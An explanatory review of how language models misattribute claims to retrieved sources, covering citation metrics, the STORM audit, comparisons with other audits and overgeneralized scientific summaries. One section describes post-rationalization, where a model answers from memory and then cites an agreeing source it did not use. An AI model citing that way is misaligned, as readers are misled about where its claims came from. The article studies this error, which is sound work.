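# Citation errors in articles that language models write from retrieved sources

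## What does it mean for a cited source to support a sentence?

A grounded article is an article that a language model writes from retrieved sources and that cites them in the text. Without such sources, a model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what training has stored in its numerical weights. Web pages supply newer and more detailed material, and the citations let a reader check the result. Chatbots with web search write short texts of this kind. In deep research systems, one or more model agents search the web, take notes and write a long cited report.

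The check often fails even though the link opens and the page is real, because the page does not contain what the sentence asserts. This commonly happens in three ways. In improper inferential linking, the model states a connection or conclusion that the cited sources do not state or establish. In inaccurate paraphrasing, it rewords a source in a way that changes a date, number, name, event or qualification. In citing an irrelevant source, it attaches a real source that does not deal with the sentence's topic. All three are failures of support, a term that needs a careful definition.

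### How a grounded article is made

Suppose someone asks for an article on the Ostrey Bridge, an invented bridge in an invented city. To find pages, the system first turns the topic into queries and sends them to a search engine. For example, the system in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has a model write questions about the topic and break each one into queries. The system then drops results from untrustworthy sites.

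A search can return far more text than a model can use at once, so the system cuts the pages into pieces and ranks them by how well they match the question or the section heading. It places the best few, called retrieved passages, in the model's input. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used 100-word passages and gave its models between three and twenty at a time. The model writes without the rest of the page, so its input may leave out a qualification that appears two paragraphs further down.

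Each passage in the input carries a number, and the model is instructed to end each sentence with the numbers of the passages it is based on, usually in square brackets. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates words, and in the basic design nothing forces them to match the passages that the sentence came from. Some designs separate citing from writing. In one of Gao and colleagues' comparisons, the model answered without any passages, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Anthropic's research product has a citation agent alongside its lead agent and search agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Anthropic also offers developers who supply their own documents a built-in function that cites claims "inferred from those sources", which replaces a written instruction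 to cite.

Finally, the system maps the markers to pages. In OpenAI's web search tool for developers, each citation includes the page's address and title, and the positions in the answer where the cited text begins and ends. Citations in the example answer in *Deep research*, OpenAI's guide to its slower multi-step models, have the same form. They don't include positions in the source, so a reader who follows the link has to search the whole page for the relevant lines.

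If the system takes the address from its own list of search results, the page exists. Some systems nevertheless produce invented references, which cite sources that do not exist. This fault is different from the three errors. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025. They called an address hallucinated if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of addresses were hallucinated, depending on the system. Others failed to open but had an archived copy, so the page had probably existed and gone offline.

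A program can test in seconds whether a cited address opens, without reading the article. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs this test, the share of addresses that failed to open fell below 1%. The test doesn't measure whether the source supports the sentence. For example, a sentence that gives the wrong opening date for the Ostrey Bridge passes if it links to a live page with the right date.

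### Support, truth and inference

A source supports a sentence if a careful reader of the source alone would accept everything in the sentence. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test for human judges in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The judges put "According to" and the source in front of the sentence, then ask whether an ordinary hearer would agree with the resulting statement. The reader may use ordinary knowledge of the language and the world, but not independent knowledge of the fact in question.

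A cited source can therefore support a false sentence or fail to support a true one. Suppose the Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931. If a model writes that date and cites a page about the bridge's repainting that gives no opening date, the sentence is true but unsupported. Now suppose a local newspaper misprinted the year as 1913, and the model repeats that date and cites the newspaper. The source supports the false sentence, and the error is the newspaper's. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the truth of the statement and the quality of the source to other measures.

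A sentence's meaning can depend on the text around it, so a judge has to work out the full meaning before checking it against the source. Rashkin and colleagues use a dialogue about the musician George Harrison, in which the system answers "he was 25 years old". Those words can't be checked on their own, so the judge has to test the full statement, that Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this statement, although it doesn't contain the number 25.

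Some inference from a source is legitimate, but how much is harder to settle. Rashkin and colleagues give a borderline example. A source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The addition is correct, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the versions shown in cinemas. Careful readers could disagree about whether the source alone supports the sentence.

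Wikipedia's volunteer editors face the same problem, and their verifiability policy allows them to add material only if a reliable source has already published it, even if they are sure it is true. The cited source must "clearly support the material as presented in the article", and the editor who adds the material must show that it does. An editor who checks a citation and does not find the material in the source may mark the passage as having failed verification, or delete it.

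Wikipedia's no original research policy forbids a kind of inference known as synthesis. If one source contains A and another contains B, an editor may not combine them to reach or imply a conclusion C that neither source contains. "A and B, therefore C" is acceptable only if a reliable source has already published that argument about the topic of the article. The same rule applies to two parts of a single source. The policy gives the example of a sentence saying that the United Nations' stated objective is to maintain international peace, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars throughout the world". Both halves may have good sources, but the word "but" implies that the UN has failed, a conclusion that no source contains. The policy also shows that changing "but" to "and", and "160" to "only 160", makes the same two facts imply that the UN has succeeded.

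In a longer example, one author, Smith, accuses another, Jones, of plagiarism for copying references from another book. An editor then accurately describes a Harvard writing manual's definition of plagiarism, under which Jones did not plagiarize. Under the policy, this is original research because no source had applied the manual to this dispute. An auditor who checked each sentence separately against the manual could easily miss the problem.

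The policy exempts routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out a person's age, if editors agree that the result is correct and fairly reflects the sources. Harrison's age would pass both Wikipedia's rule and Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test. For other deductions, Wikipedia's rule is stricter because it requires the conclusion itself to appear in a source, whereas the test also accepts a conclusion that the sources jointly establish. A model that draws a sound deduction of this kind from two cited pages therefore breaks Wikipedia's rule but does not commit improper inferential linking.

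### Citation recall and citation precision

Most later studies compare systems using measures from Gao and colleagues or adaptations of them. These measures are based on entailment. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis follows from it. Software for judging entailment takes two texts and returns 1 if it judges that the first entails the second, and 0 otherwise. Let φ(P, s) = 1 when the passages P entail the sentence s, and let C be all the passages that the sentence cites, joined into one text.

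Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, support. For one sentence:

> recall(s) = 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to the support of their sentence. A citation fails if the sentence is unsupported. It also fails if the passage neither supports the sentence alone nor is needed by the others, which is the case that Gao and colleagues call "irrelevant". For one citation c:

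> precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and either φ(c, s) = 1 or φ(C without c, s) = 0; otherwise 0.

An article's recall is the average score of its sentences, and its precision is the average score of its citations. If two cited passages each support the whole sentence, both pass the precision test. Gao and colleagues intended this because human writers often cite more sources than they need.

For example, a language model might write a four-sentence article on the Ostrey Bridge from five retrieved passages. Passage A gives the opening as May 1931 and the main span as 210 metres. Passage B names the engineer Ada Lindqvist as the designer. Passage C reports that the city closed the bridge to lorries in 1988, after inspectors found cracks. Passage D mentions that lorries have not used the bridge since the late 1980s. Passage E gives the number of road deaths in the city as 41 in 1987 and 29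 in 1989.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main span of the Ostrey Bridge is 210 metres long. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| Ada Lindqvist designed the bridge, which opened in 1931. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| The city closed the bridge to lorries in 1988. | C, D | 1 | C: 1, D: 0 |
| The closure made the city's roads safer. | E | 0 | E: 0 |

A claim is the smallest part of a sentence that can be true or false by itself, and the second sentence contains two. Each passage supports only one of them, so both citations are needed and both pass. In the third sentence, C is enough by itself. D fails because it lacks the year and the sentence is fully supported without it. The fourth sentence is unsupported because E records a fall in deaths but no cause. Citing C as well would not help, since neither passage connects the closure with the fall. Three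 of the four sentences are supported, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the six citations pass, so citation precision is 67%.

D is about this bridge and these lorries, and E is about the safety of this city's roads, so an auditor checking these citations for irrelevant sources would find none, rather than a third of them. The word "irrelevant" in the formula is wider than the error type because it includes passages on the right subject that add nothing to the other citations. In the plainest case of the error, where a sentence's only citation leads to an unrelated page, the citation scores 0 because the sentence is unsupported, not because the formula classes the citation as irrelevant.

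Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula wrongly penalises partial support. Their human annotators used a more generous rule: a citation passes if the sentence has full support and the cited passage supplies at least part of it. By that rule, D passes and the precision of the example rises to 83%. The formula can also fail every citation for a fact that needs one. If a sentence needs B and also cites two passages that each give only the opening date, the formula fails both of those passages because either could be removed without loss. Removing both, however, would leave the date unsupported.

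The researchers kept the formula because they knew of no software in 2023 that could recognise partial support. Their program's decisions matched their annotators' judgements 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. When the program flagged a citation as irrelevant, the annotators agreed about two thirds of the time.

Recall scores a sentence 0 whether four of its five claims are supported or none are. It also depends on what entailment software can detect. The software would probably pass the United Nations sentence, because both facts are in the sources and only the word "but" conveys the judgment. Gao and colleagues' formula also counts an uncited sentence as a failure, even if it only combines the two sentences before it. They thought sentences that need no citation were rare enough to ignore. In *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), annotators traced each statement in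 a set of model answers to its origin. They found that 87.0% came from the retrieved passages, 9.3% followed from earlier statements in the same answer (such as a subtraction, or an admission that the documents held no answer), 3.1% came from parametric knowledge and 0.6% repeated the user's question.

Xu and colleagues also object that support is too low a bar for a good citation. In their example, a model explains inertia and cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script does support the sentence, but a physics book would be a better source, and recall and precision would be the same for either. Their objection seems right about the quality of citations, but it isn't a reason to reject support as the minimum, and the three errors all fall below that minimum.

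### Correctness and faithfulness

Everything so far compares a finished sentence with a page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call the result of that comparison citation correctness. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for writing from retrieved passages.) They distinguish citation correctness from citation faithfulness, which concerns whether the model used the cited source in producing the sentence. For a citation to be faithful, the document must be among those retrieved and support the statement, but their formal definition also requires that it had a causal effect on the statement.

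In one example, a model is asked for Germany's capital and answers Berlin. One retrieved document names Berlin as the capital, and another praises the city's nightlife. If the model took its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model answered from what it learned in training and then chose the first document because it agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The reader sees the same text in both cases. If the model instead chose the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

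A citation can also be faithful, naming the passage the model really used, and still not support the sentence. For example, a model can paraphrase a passage inaccurately, changing 1931 to 1913, and then cite that passage. A reader who relies on the date still gets it wrong. An unfaithful citation, to a page the model didn't use, is good enough for that reader if the page contains the fact. But the page and the sentence may agree only by luck, or because the answer was already in the model's parametric knowledge, and that agreement may not hold on subjects where this knowledge is thin or out of date.

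An auditor who has only the article and its sources can judge whether a citation is correct, but testing whether it is faithful requires access to the system. One test is to alter the relevant fact in the cited document and run the model again. If the sentence depended on that document, it should change, or the model should use other evidence. Few such experiments have been done so far, but *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

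## How were the three error types identified, and do other audits agree?

The three error types come from Shao and colleagues' study of STORM, a program that researches a topic on the web and writes a Wikipedia-style article on it. The study is mainly about the research and planning that come before the writing. In a short appendix on citation errors, one of the researchers sorted the sentences that a checking program had flagged in ten articles. Other researchers have sorted such sentences into different categories, and they disagree about which errors are most common.

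### How STORM writes an article

STORM has a language model name topics related to the requested one, then collects the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. The model uses these to derive five points of view on the requested topic, and STORM adds a sixth, that of a writer who covers the basic facts. An event planner, for example, might ask about the transport and budget for an Olympic opening ceremony, which a layperson might not think of. For each point of view, the model then simulates an interview of up to five questions, playing both a Wikipedia writer who asks them and an expert who answers from search results. The interviews find an average of about 100 different sources per article. The average fell to about 40 when Shao and colleagues had the model write all its questions at once, without interviews.

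The model next drafts an outline from what it learned in training and revises it using the interviews. To select sources for each section, STORM compares the section's title and subheadings with the collected sources using Sentence-BERT, a program that converts texts into lists of numbers that are close to each other when the texts have similar meanings. STORM passes the closest matches to GPT-4, which writes the section with citations. STORM therefore chooses sources by the section's subject, before GPT-4 writes any of its sentences. After GPT-4 has written all the sections separately, STORM joins them and has the model delete repetitions and write a summary for the top.

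Shao and colleagues tested STORM on 100 topics from the most-edited Wikipedia pages of each month from February 2022 to September 2023. They wanted articles too recent for the models to have seen in training. They removed each topic's Wikipedia article from STORM's search results and limited STORM's articles to about 3,000 words.

### How one reader arrived at three types

Shao and colleagues scored the citations with Gao and colleagues' formulas for citation recall and precision. They used Mistral 7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to check whether the cited passages entailed each sentence. Citation recall was 84.83% and citation precision was 85.18%, so Mistral classified about 15% of sentences as unsupported. To find out why, the researchers drew ten articles at random, and one researcher read every sentence in them that Mistral had flagged.

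| What the reader found | Share of flagged sentences |
|---|---|
| The sentence has no citation | 47% |
| The cited source does support the sentence | 15% |
| Improper inferential linking | 14% |
| Software had split the sentence wrongly | 12% |
| Inaccurate paraphrasing | 7% |
| Citing an irrelevant source | 4% |
| Other | 1% |

Most of the flagged sentences therefore had no faulty citation. Nearly half cited nothing, which the recall formula counts as a failure. The reader judged Mistral wrong in another 15%. The splitting errors arose because sentence-splitting software can divide text in the wrong place at strings such as "et al." or "No.12847".

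Apart from the 1%, the three error types make up the remaining quarter. Improper inferential linking accounts for 56% of that quarter, inaccurate paraphrasing for 28% and irrelevant sources for 16%. If the ten articles were typical of the hundred, Mistral caught an error of one of these types in about 4% of all STORM's sentences, far below the 15% that the recall score suggests. Shao and colleagues illustrate each type with one sentence: a claim about religion in the town of Lahaina, a misreported milestone for the Crimean Bridge, and a comparison between a supposed superconductor and a video game.

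Shao and colleagues conclude that the model's main weakness is a tendency to make improper links between pieces of information in its input. The audit gives this conclusion some support, but the numbers behind it are small. They publish percentages without counts, but these allow a rough estimate of how many sentences were flagged. A share of 1% requires at least 67 flagged sentences, because one in 66 would round to 2%. At the upper end, ten articles of 3,000 words, with 20 words to a sentence, would contain 1,500 sentences, and Mistral would have flagged about 230 of them. Across that range, the 4% for irrelevant sources would represent three to nine sentences, the 7% for inaccurate paraphrasing five to 16, and the 14% for improper inferential linking nine to 32. Near the low end, the two most common types would swap ranks if a second reader had sorted three sentences differently.

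No second reader classified the errors, and later work suggests that readers often sort such errors differently. For *TRACE* (2026), five trained research assistants marked the errors in 90 answers from systems that recommend places to tourists and cite evidence. Their agreement on the type of error was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They often agreed that an answer contained errors but chose different categories. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) covers a narrower task, checking numbers in scientific papers written by AI agents. When an annotator relabelled 20 of those numbers without seeing the original labels, 75% of the new labels matched the originals.

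The audit's results also depend on how Shao and colleagues selected sentences. Their reader saw only those that Mistral had flagged, and so missed any unsupported sentence that Mistral had passed. A small model seems more likely to overlook an altered year, or an unwarranted "therefore" between two accurate facts, than a citation to a page on another subject. If so, the audit undercounts inferential and paraphrasing errors. It also undercounts irrelevant sources, because an irrelevant citation next to a supporting one lowers only the precision score, which Shao and colleagues did not examine. It is hard to tell which bias is larger.

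An evaluation of WikiCrow, another program that writes Wikipedia-style articles, used experts instead of software to check citations. According to The Signpost (2024), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, the evaluators drew 375 statements from 240 WikiCrow articles and their Wikipedia counterparts, then shuffled them so that the experts did not know the source of each. The experts found that 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's had a citation that did not support them. Expert grading catches errors that a program would pass, and including Wikipedia's articles allows a comparison with human writers on the same subjects. But the experts graded each statement only as supported, unsupported or uncited, so the evaluation can't confirm the three error types or their order.

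The choice of topics probably kept the share of irrelevant sources low, because Wikipedia's most edited pages tend to be about prominent people and events, on which a search engine finds many sources. In *STORM*, a review of the system for the same newspaper, Bayer describes a test article on the German Press Council, a subject with few good sources in English. Its references included pages on Luxembourg's press council, the German Ethics Council, and Germany and the UN Security Council. Bayer blames the search step for most of this, but notes that the simulated experts did not reject the pages either, although they were instructed to make sure that the gathered information supported every sentence. This is only one article, but its three off-topic sources equal the lowest estimate for all ten articles in the audit.

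Finally, the 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the articles. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they may not have improved equally on each type of error.

### What the Wikipedia editors noticed

Shao and colleagues also had ten Wikipedia editors assess STORM's articles, which gives some evidence that doesn't depend on Mistral. Each editor had made at least 500 edits over more than a year. For each of 20 topics, two editors compared STORM's article with one by a simpler system that searches for the topic and the section titles but conducts no interviews. Among other things, they rated verifiability from 1 to 7, applying Wikipedia's ban on original research.

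STORM averaged 3.80 for verifiability and the simpler system 3.85, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.84). On the editors' scale, 3 means an article supports its claims inconsistently and 4 means it usually supports them. Editors preferred STORM's article in 26 of 40 comparisons and found its articles clearly better organised, so the additional research improved the articles without making them easier to verify. Editors agreed only weakly on verifiability (0.388, on the same kind of scale as in *TRACE*), though they agreed even less on the other four qualities they rated.

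Shao and colleagues examined why editors preferred the simpler system to STORM in 14 comparisons. They set aside three in which the editor's preference contradicted the editor's own ratings. In more than half of the remaining 11, STORM had the lower verifiability score. They traced low scores to unverifiable connections between two pieces of information or between a piece of information and the topic.

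The editors' written comments are consistent with this. Eleven concern the association of unrelated sources, which Shao and colleagues call red herrings. Only emotional or biased wording drew more comments, with 12. In their summary on the project's website, Shao and colleagues name red herrings as the major challenge.

Not all of the 11 remarks describe improper inferential linking. One editor complained that a long digression about the rock band Kiss didn't belong in an article on the 2022 grand final of Australian football, but a digression can be accurate and well sourced. Another wrote that some sources in an article about a film "aren't directly related", which sounds more like citing irrelevant sources. One of the clearest descriptions of improper linking appears among the remarks on bias, where an editor of the article on Typhoon Hinnamnor objected to links with climate change "unless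 explicitly connected by the source". The comments show that experienced editors noticed unwarranted connections without being asked to look for that error in particular, but not how often it occurred.

### Other audits put different errors first

*AutoSurvey* (Wang, Guo et al., 2024) describes a program that writes surveys of the scientific literature. For each subsection, the program retrieves 60 computer science papers and gives their opening pages to a model, Claude 3 Haiku in the main experiments, which writes the text. The researchers examined 100 unsupported claims together with the papers they cited. They classified 51% as overgeneralization, in which a claim applies a source's conclusion more broadly than the source supports, 39% as misalignment, such as citing an irrelevant paper, and 10% as misinterpretation, in which a claim misrepresents a related paper.

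Going beyond the source is the most common error in both audits, making up about half of the errors once sentences with no faulty citation are excluded from the STORM figures. The other two categories differ in rank, with unrelated citations second in Wang and colleagues' audit, at 39% of errors, and third in Shao and colleagues', at 16%. This difference may be partly due to the material, since many computer science papers mention the same methods, and a paper that mentions a method can easily be mistaken for the one that introduced it. In Wang and colleagues' example of misalignment, a sentence about the European privacy law GDPR cites a paper that mentions the law as if the paper had proposed it. That paper is related to the law, so another auditor might not have called it irrelevant.

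Their example of misinterpretation is harder to classify. The sentence gives an ordinary description of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. The cited paper is about a different phenomenon and mentions some limitations of in-context learning. The sentence doesn't change any date, number or name, and a reader using Shao and colleagues' types might well have put it under irrelevant sources.

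Wang and colleagues' audit also lacks a category for claims that the software flagged by mistake. Shao and colleagues' reader found that 15% of flagged sentences were such mistakes, and Wang and colleagues' flagged claims very likely include some too. At the greatest length tested, Wang and colleagues' scoring method gave surveys written by human experts a citation recall of 86.33%, against 82.25% for the program, so it also flagged about one in seven of the experts' claims.

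The two teams explain the leading error differently. Wang and colleagues take overgeneralization as a sign that models still rely heavily on their parametric knowledge, while Shao and colleagues blame the linking of passages in the model's input. Both explanations are about what the model used while writing, but neither team tested this.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, used human judgments rather than software to identify unsupported sentences. They gave models a question and three or four short excerpts from web pages, and asked for an answer several sentences long. Three paid annotators compared each sentence with the whole set of excerpts, not with a particular citation, and the majority decided whether it was supported. The researchers then examined 30 unsupported sentences from each of three combinations of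 model and documents, and all 17 from WebGPT, an OpenAI model trained to answer questions from web pages.

They report retrieval failure in 54% of the sentences, hallucinated facts in 72% and incorrect synthesis in 14%. These shares add up to 140% because the categories overlap. Retrieval failure means that the documents did not contain an answer to the question, whereas the other two categories describe the sentence itself. The percentages also have different bases. According to the counts in the appendix, 15 of the 107 sentences were annotation errors. Retrieval failure is 50 of the other 92, but the shares for the other two categories are 77 and 15 out of all 107. Without the annotation errors, hallucinated facts rise to 84% and incorrect synthesis to 16%. The counts are easier to interpret when separated by the quality of the documents:

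| | Hallucinated facts | Incorrect synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Documents relevant to the question | 36 | 6 |
| Documents not relevant to the question | 41 | 9 |

Poor search results explain only part of the problem. Even when the documents were relevant, 36 of 42 unsupported sentences contained material that was not in the documents.

The mix of error types also depends on the model. Incorrect synthesis accounts for seven of WebGPT's 17 unsupported sentences, but only eight of the 75 from the other models. Chen and colleagues suggest that WebGPT relies more on the documents. With the same documents, 3% of WebGPT's sentences were unsupported, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5 and 32% for Alpaca, a small open model. A model that adds little from memory will have few unsupported sentences, and more of them will be mistakes in combining sources, so the share of synthesis errors can rise as a model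 improves.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), researchers trained a model to cite better and inspected its answers to 30 questions. They attributed most of the citation errors (63.16%) to misinterpretation of the cited passages, 31.58% to redundant citations of irrelevant passages and 5.26% to mixed-up passage numbers. These percentages match 12, 6 and 1 out of 19, so they are probably based on only 19 errors. Misinterpretation here also includes faulty reasoning on questions that require several facts in sequence, and Shao and colleagues would presumably have called some of these errors improper inferential linking.

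### Matching the categories

Several classifications from 2026 divide the errors more finely. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces errors to particular agents in a research system, annotators chose among six labels for each sentence. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) covers scientific papers and has separate categories for wrong numbers, wrong entities, over-generalization and claims that are the opposite of what the source reports. The researchers created part of their data by distorting citations on purpose, so the category frequencies don't reflect how often each error occurs naturally. They also found real cases in the published literature, including a sentence that cites a statistical study of 220 papers as if it were a recommendation on the number of focus groups.

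*Beyond fabrication* is the most informative of these audits about altered facts. The researchers checked numbers in papers by AI agents against the files from the agents' own experiments. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, run, measure or statistic. The researchers could not find the other six, but did not conclude that the agents had made them up. After adjusting for samples that contained too many claims of certain kinds, the researchers calculated that 81% of unsupported numbers had come from the wrong place.

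The definitions in *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test for software that detects unsupported content, show that errors of inference and paraphrase can be hard to separate. Its overgeneralization category includes drawing a general conclusion from one example, which is improper inferential linking, but also changing how certain or strong a claim is. If a source reports that a drug "may" help and the article states that it does, the writer has dropped a qualification, which is inaccurate paraphrasing.

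The table below gives the closest match for the main categories. The percentages are the published ones, rounded.

| Classification | Category | Closest of the three types | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Overgeneralization (51%) | Improper inferential linking | May include dropped qualifications |
| Wang and colleagues | Misalignment (39%) | Citing an irrelevant source | Includes papers that mention the subject |
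| Wang and colleagues | Misinterpretation (10%) | Inaccurate paraphrasing | The published example changes no detail |
| Chen and colleagues | Retrieval failure (54%) | Citing an irrelevant source | Describes the documents, not a citation |
| Chen and colleagues | Hallucinated facts (72%) | No clear match | An added fact may be neither a conclusion nor a changed detail |
| Chen and colleagues | Incorrect synthesis (14%) | Improper inferential linking or inaccurate paraphrasing | The published example reverses a comparison in the source |
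| *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* | Misinterpretation (63%) | Inaccurate paraphrasing | Includes faulty reasoning |
| *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* | Redundant citations (32%) | Citing an irrelevant source | The sentence may have support from another citation |
| *Beyond fabrication* | Wrong source (81%, adjusted) | Inaccurate paraphrasing | Covers only numbers, checked against experiment files |
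| *SHAM-Bench* | Overgeneralization | Improper inferential linking | Includes changes in certainty |
| *How Are Citations Wrong?* | Wrong number, wrong entity or opposite claim | Inaccurate paraphrasing | Covers scientific papers |

The largest mismatch concerns hallucinated facts, which dominate Chen and colleagues' results. Shao and colleagues have no such category and write that invented content was not the main problem. GPT-4 may have added less unsupported content than the earlier models did, but the two teams might also have classified the same error differently. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is an answer with advice to buy shares from a broker or on a trading website, when the documents cover how shares work but not where to buy them. Shao and colleagues' Lahaina sentence has much the same fault, because its source covers religion in Hawaii but never mentions Lahaina. They call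 this improper inferential linking, but Chen and colleagues would probably have called it a hallucinated fact.

The percentages would not be comparable even if the definitions were identical, because they are shares of different things. Shao and colleagues' figures are shares of the sentences that one program flagged, including those with no citation. Wang and colleagues counted claims, and Chen and colleagues counted sentences that people had judged against all the documents at once. The 2024 study of fine-grained rewards included superfluous citations, which an audit of unsupported sentences can miss. None of the studies sorted the same sentences under two of these schemes, which a fair comparison would require.

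## How do models come to state conclusions that their sources do not?

Improper inferential linking is easy to miss because the separate facts are often correct and the citations lead to relevant pages. The model may add only a word, such as "therefore" or "still", and a reader who checks only the names and dates won't notice it.

### The forms of the error

The table shows the main forms, using the invented Ostrey Bridge.

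| Form | What the sources contain | What the article states |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated cause | The city closed the bridge to lorries in 1988. Road deaths fell between 1987 and 1989. | The closure made the city's roads safer. |
| Unstated comparison | Inspectors found cracks in the Ostrey Bridge. A page on the nearby Harbour Bridge doesn't mention its condition. | The Ostrey Bridge was in worse condition than the Harbour Bridge. |
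| General to particular | Most of the region's bridges from the 1930s have riveted steel frames. | The Ostrey Bridge has a riveted steel frame. |
| Wider scope | In a survey, 40 drivers from one haulage company opposed the closure. | Lorry drivers opposed the closure. |
| Raised certainty | One engineer blames heavy lorries for the cracks, and another blames the original steel. | Heavy lorries caused the cracks. |

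For the first form, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes how to answer carefully when the evidence shows only that two things occurred together. A careful answer acknowledges that the evidence cannot establish a cause, names specific obstacles and proposes further checks. In the bridge example, one obstacle could be a new speed limit in the same year. An encyclopedia article rarely has room for all this, but it can report the two facts without the causal claim.

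Wider scope and raised certainty often appear together. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) groups them as "overclaim" errors, along with overstated exclusivity, such as calling a bridge the only one of its kind. A checklist for summaries in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes checks for hypotheses presented as established facts and for one study's claim presented as a broader consensus. *RIGOURATE* (2026) identifies "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "completely" as among the words typical of overstated scientific claims.

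These two forms overlap with inaccurate paraphrasing, such as dropping a "may". In the bridge example, both engineers are certain, so there is no "may" to drop. The model overstates the evidence by adopting one engineer's view and leaving out the other's. Studies of overstatement usually count both inaccurate paraphrasing and improper linking, so their rates are higher than the rate of improper linking alone.

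### The sentence about Lahaina

STORM wrote that religion has been the most important part of life in Lahaina, Hawaii, throughout the town's history. It cited a page called "Religion, Beliefs & Spirituality", which Shao and colleagues note never mentions Lahaina. A US National Park Service page has the same title and nearly the same wording, so it is almost certainly the one STORM cited. Comparing STORM's sentence with this page phrase by phrase shows where the sentence goes beyond its source.

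| STORM's sentence | The page | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "Throughout its history" | The page gives no such period, and its next sentence is about "Ancient Hawaiians" | No: wider scope in time |
| "religion has remained" | "Religion was" | No: the past becomes a state that continues today |
| "the paramount aspect of Hawaiian life" | The same words | Yes |
| "in Lahaina" | The page describes Hawaiian life in general | No: general to particular |
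| "permeating every daily activity and significant event" | Nearly the same words, in a longer list | Yes |

More than half of the sentence is copied closely from the page, so it looks well sourced. The additions about time are the hardest to defend. The page covers ancient beliefs and then how religion "continued to evolve with each generation" as immigrants arrived from Europe and Asia. Religion could still have stayed paramount, but that claim isn't on the page.

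The words "in Lahaina" are easier to defend, because Lahaina is in Hawaii and what was true of Hawaiian life was probably true there. But a general description of a people allows local exceptions, and a reader who sees the citation will assume that the source covers religion in that town. Removing the unsupported words would leave the claim that religion was once the paramount aspect of Hawaiian life, which the page supports but which is no longer about Lahaina.

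STORM selects sources by section heading, so a page on Hawaiian religion would rank high for a section on the town's culture or beliefs. The error may have arisen because GPT-4 then had to write about Lahaina from a source about Hawaii, and added the town's name to make the material fit. Shao and colleagues did not test this explanation. The problem extended beyond one sentence. A Wikipedia editor who reviewed the same article counted 17 uses of the word "significant" and complained of vague, unsupported claims about the town's political importance.

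### Summaries that are broader than the study

Widened scope is easiest to measure when a model summarises a single text, because researchers can compare the summary's conclusion directly with the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) makes this comparison for 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models wrote 4,300 of them from 200 abstracts in leading medical and general science journals, and the other 600 from full medical articles.

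Two coders looked for three changes in the conclusions. The first turns a conclusion into a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category that gives no quantity, such as "some" or "75%". The second changes the past tense to the present. For example, one study found that coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats of a certain type, and the summary stated that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The third turns a description into a recommendation. One abstract said its results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease, and the summary stated that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

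One study concluded that a weekly injection of dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This generic claim omits the doses, the duration and the placebo, and it adds that the drug is safe, which the study's conclusion doesn't mention.

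Peters and Chin-Yee counted an overgeneralization when a summary contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds and the original contained none. With a plain request to summarise 100 medical abstracts, the rates for the newer models were:

| Model | Summaries with an overgeneralization |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% |
| DeepSeek | 29% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% |
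| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% |

The opposite change, from a broad conclusion to a narrow one, occurred in 2% to 5% of summaries. Random mistakes would not explain such a strong tendency to broaden conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in NEJM Journal Watch's summaries of the same full articles. Medical experts write those summaries for other experts. Press officers, who have more reason to promote a finding, might state broad conclusions more often than these experts do.

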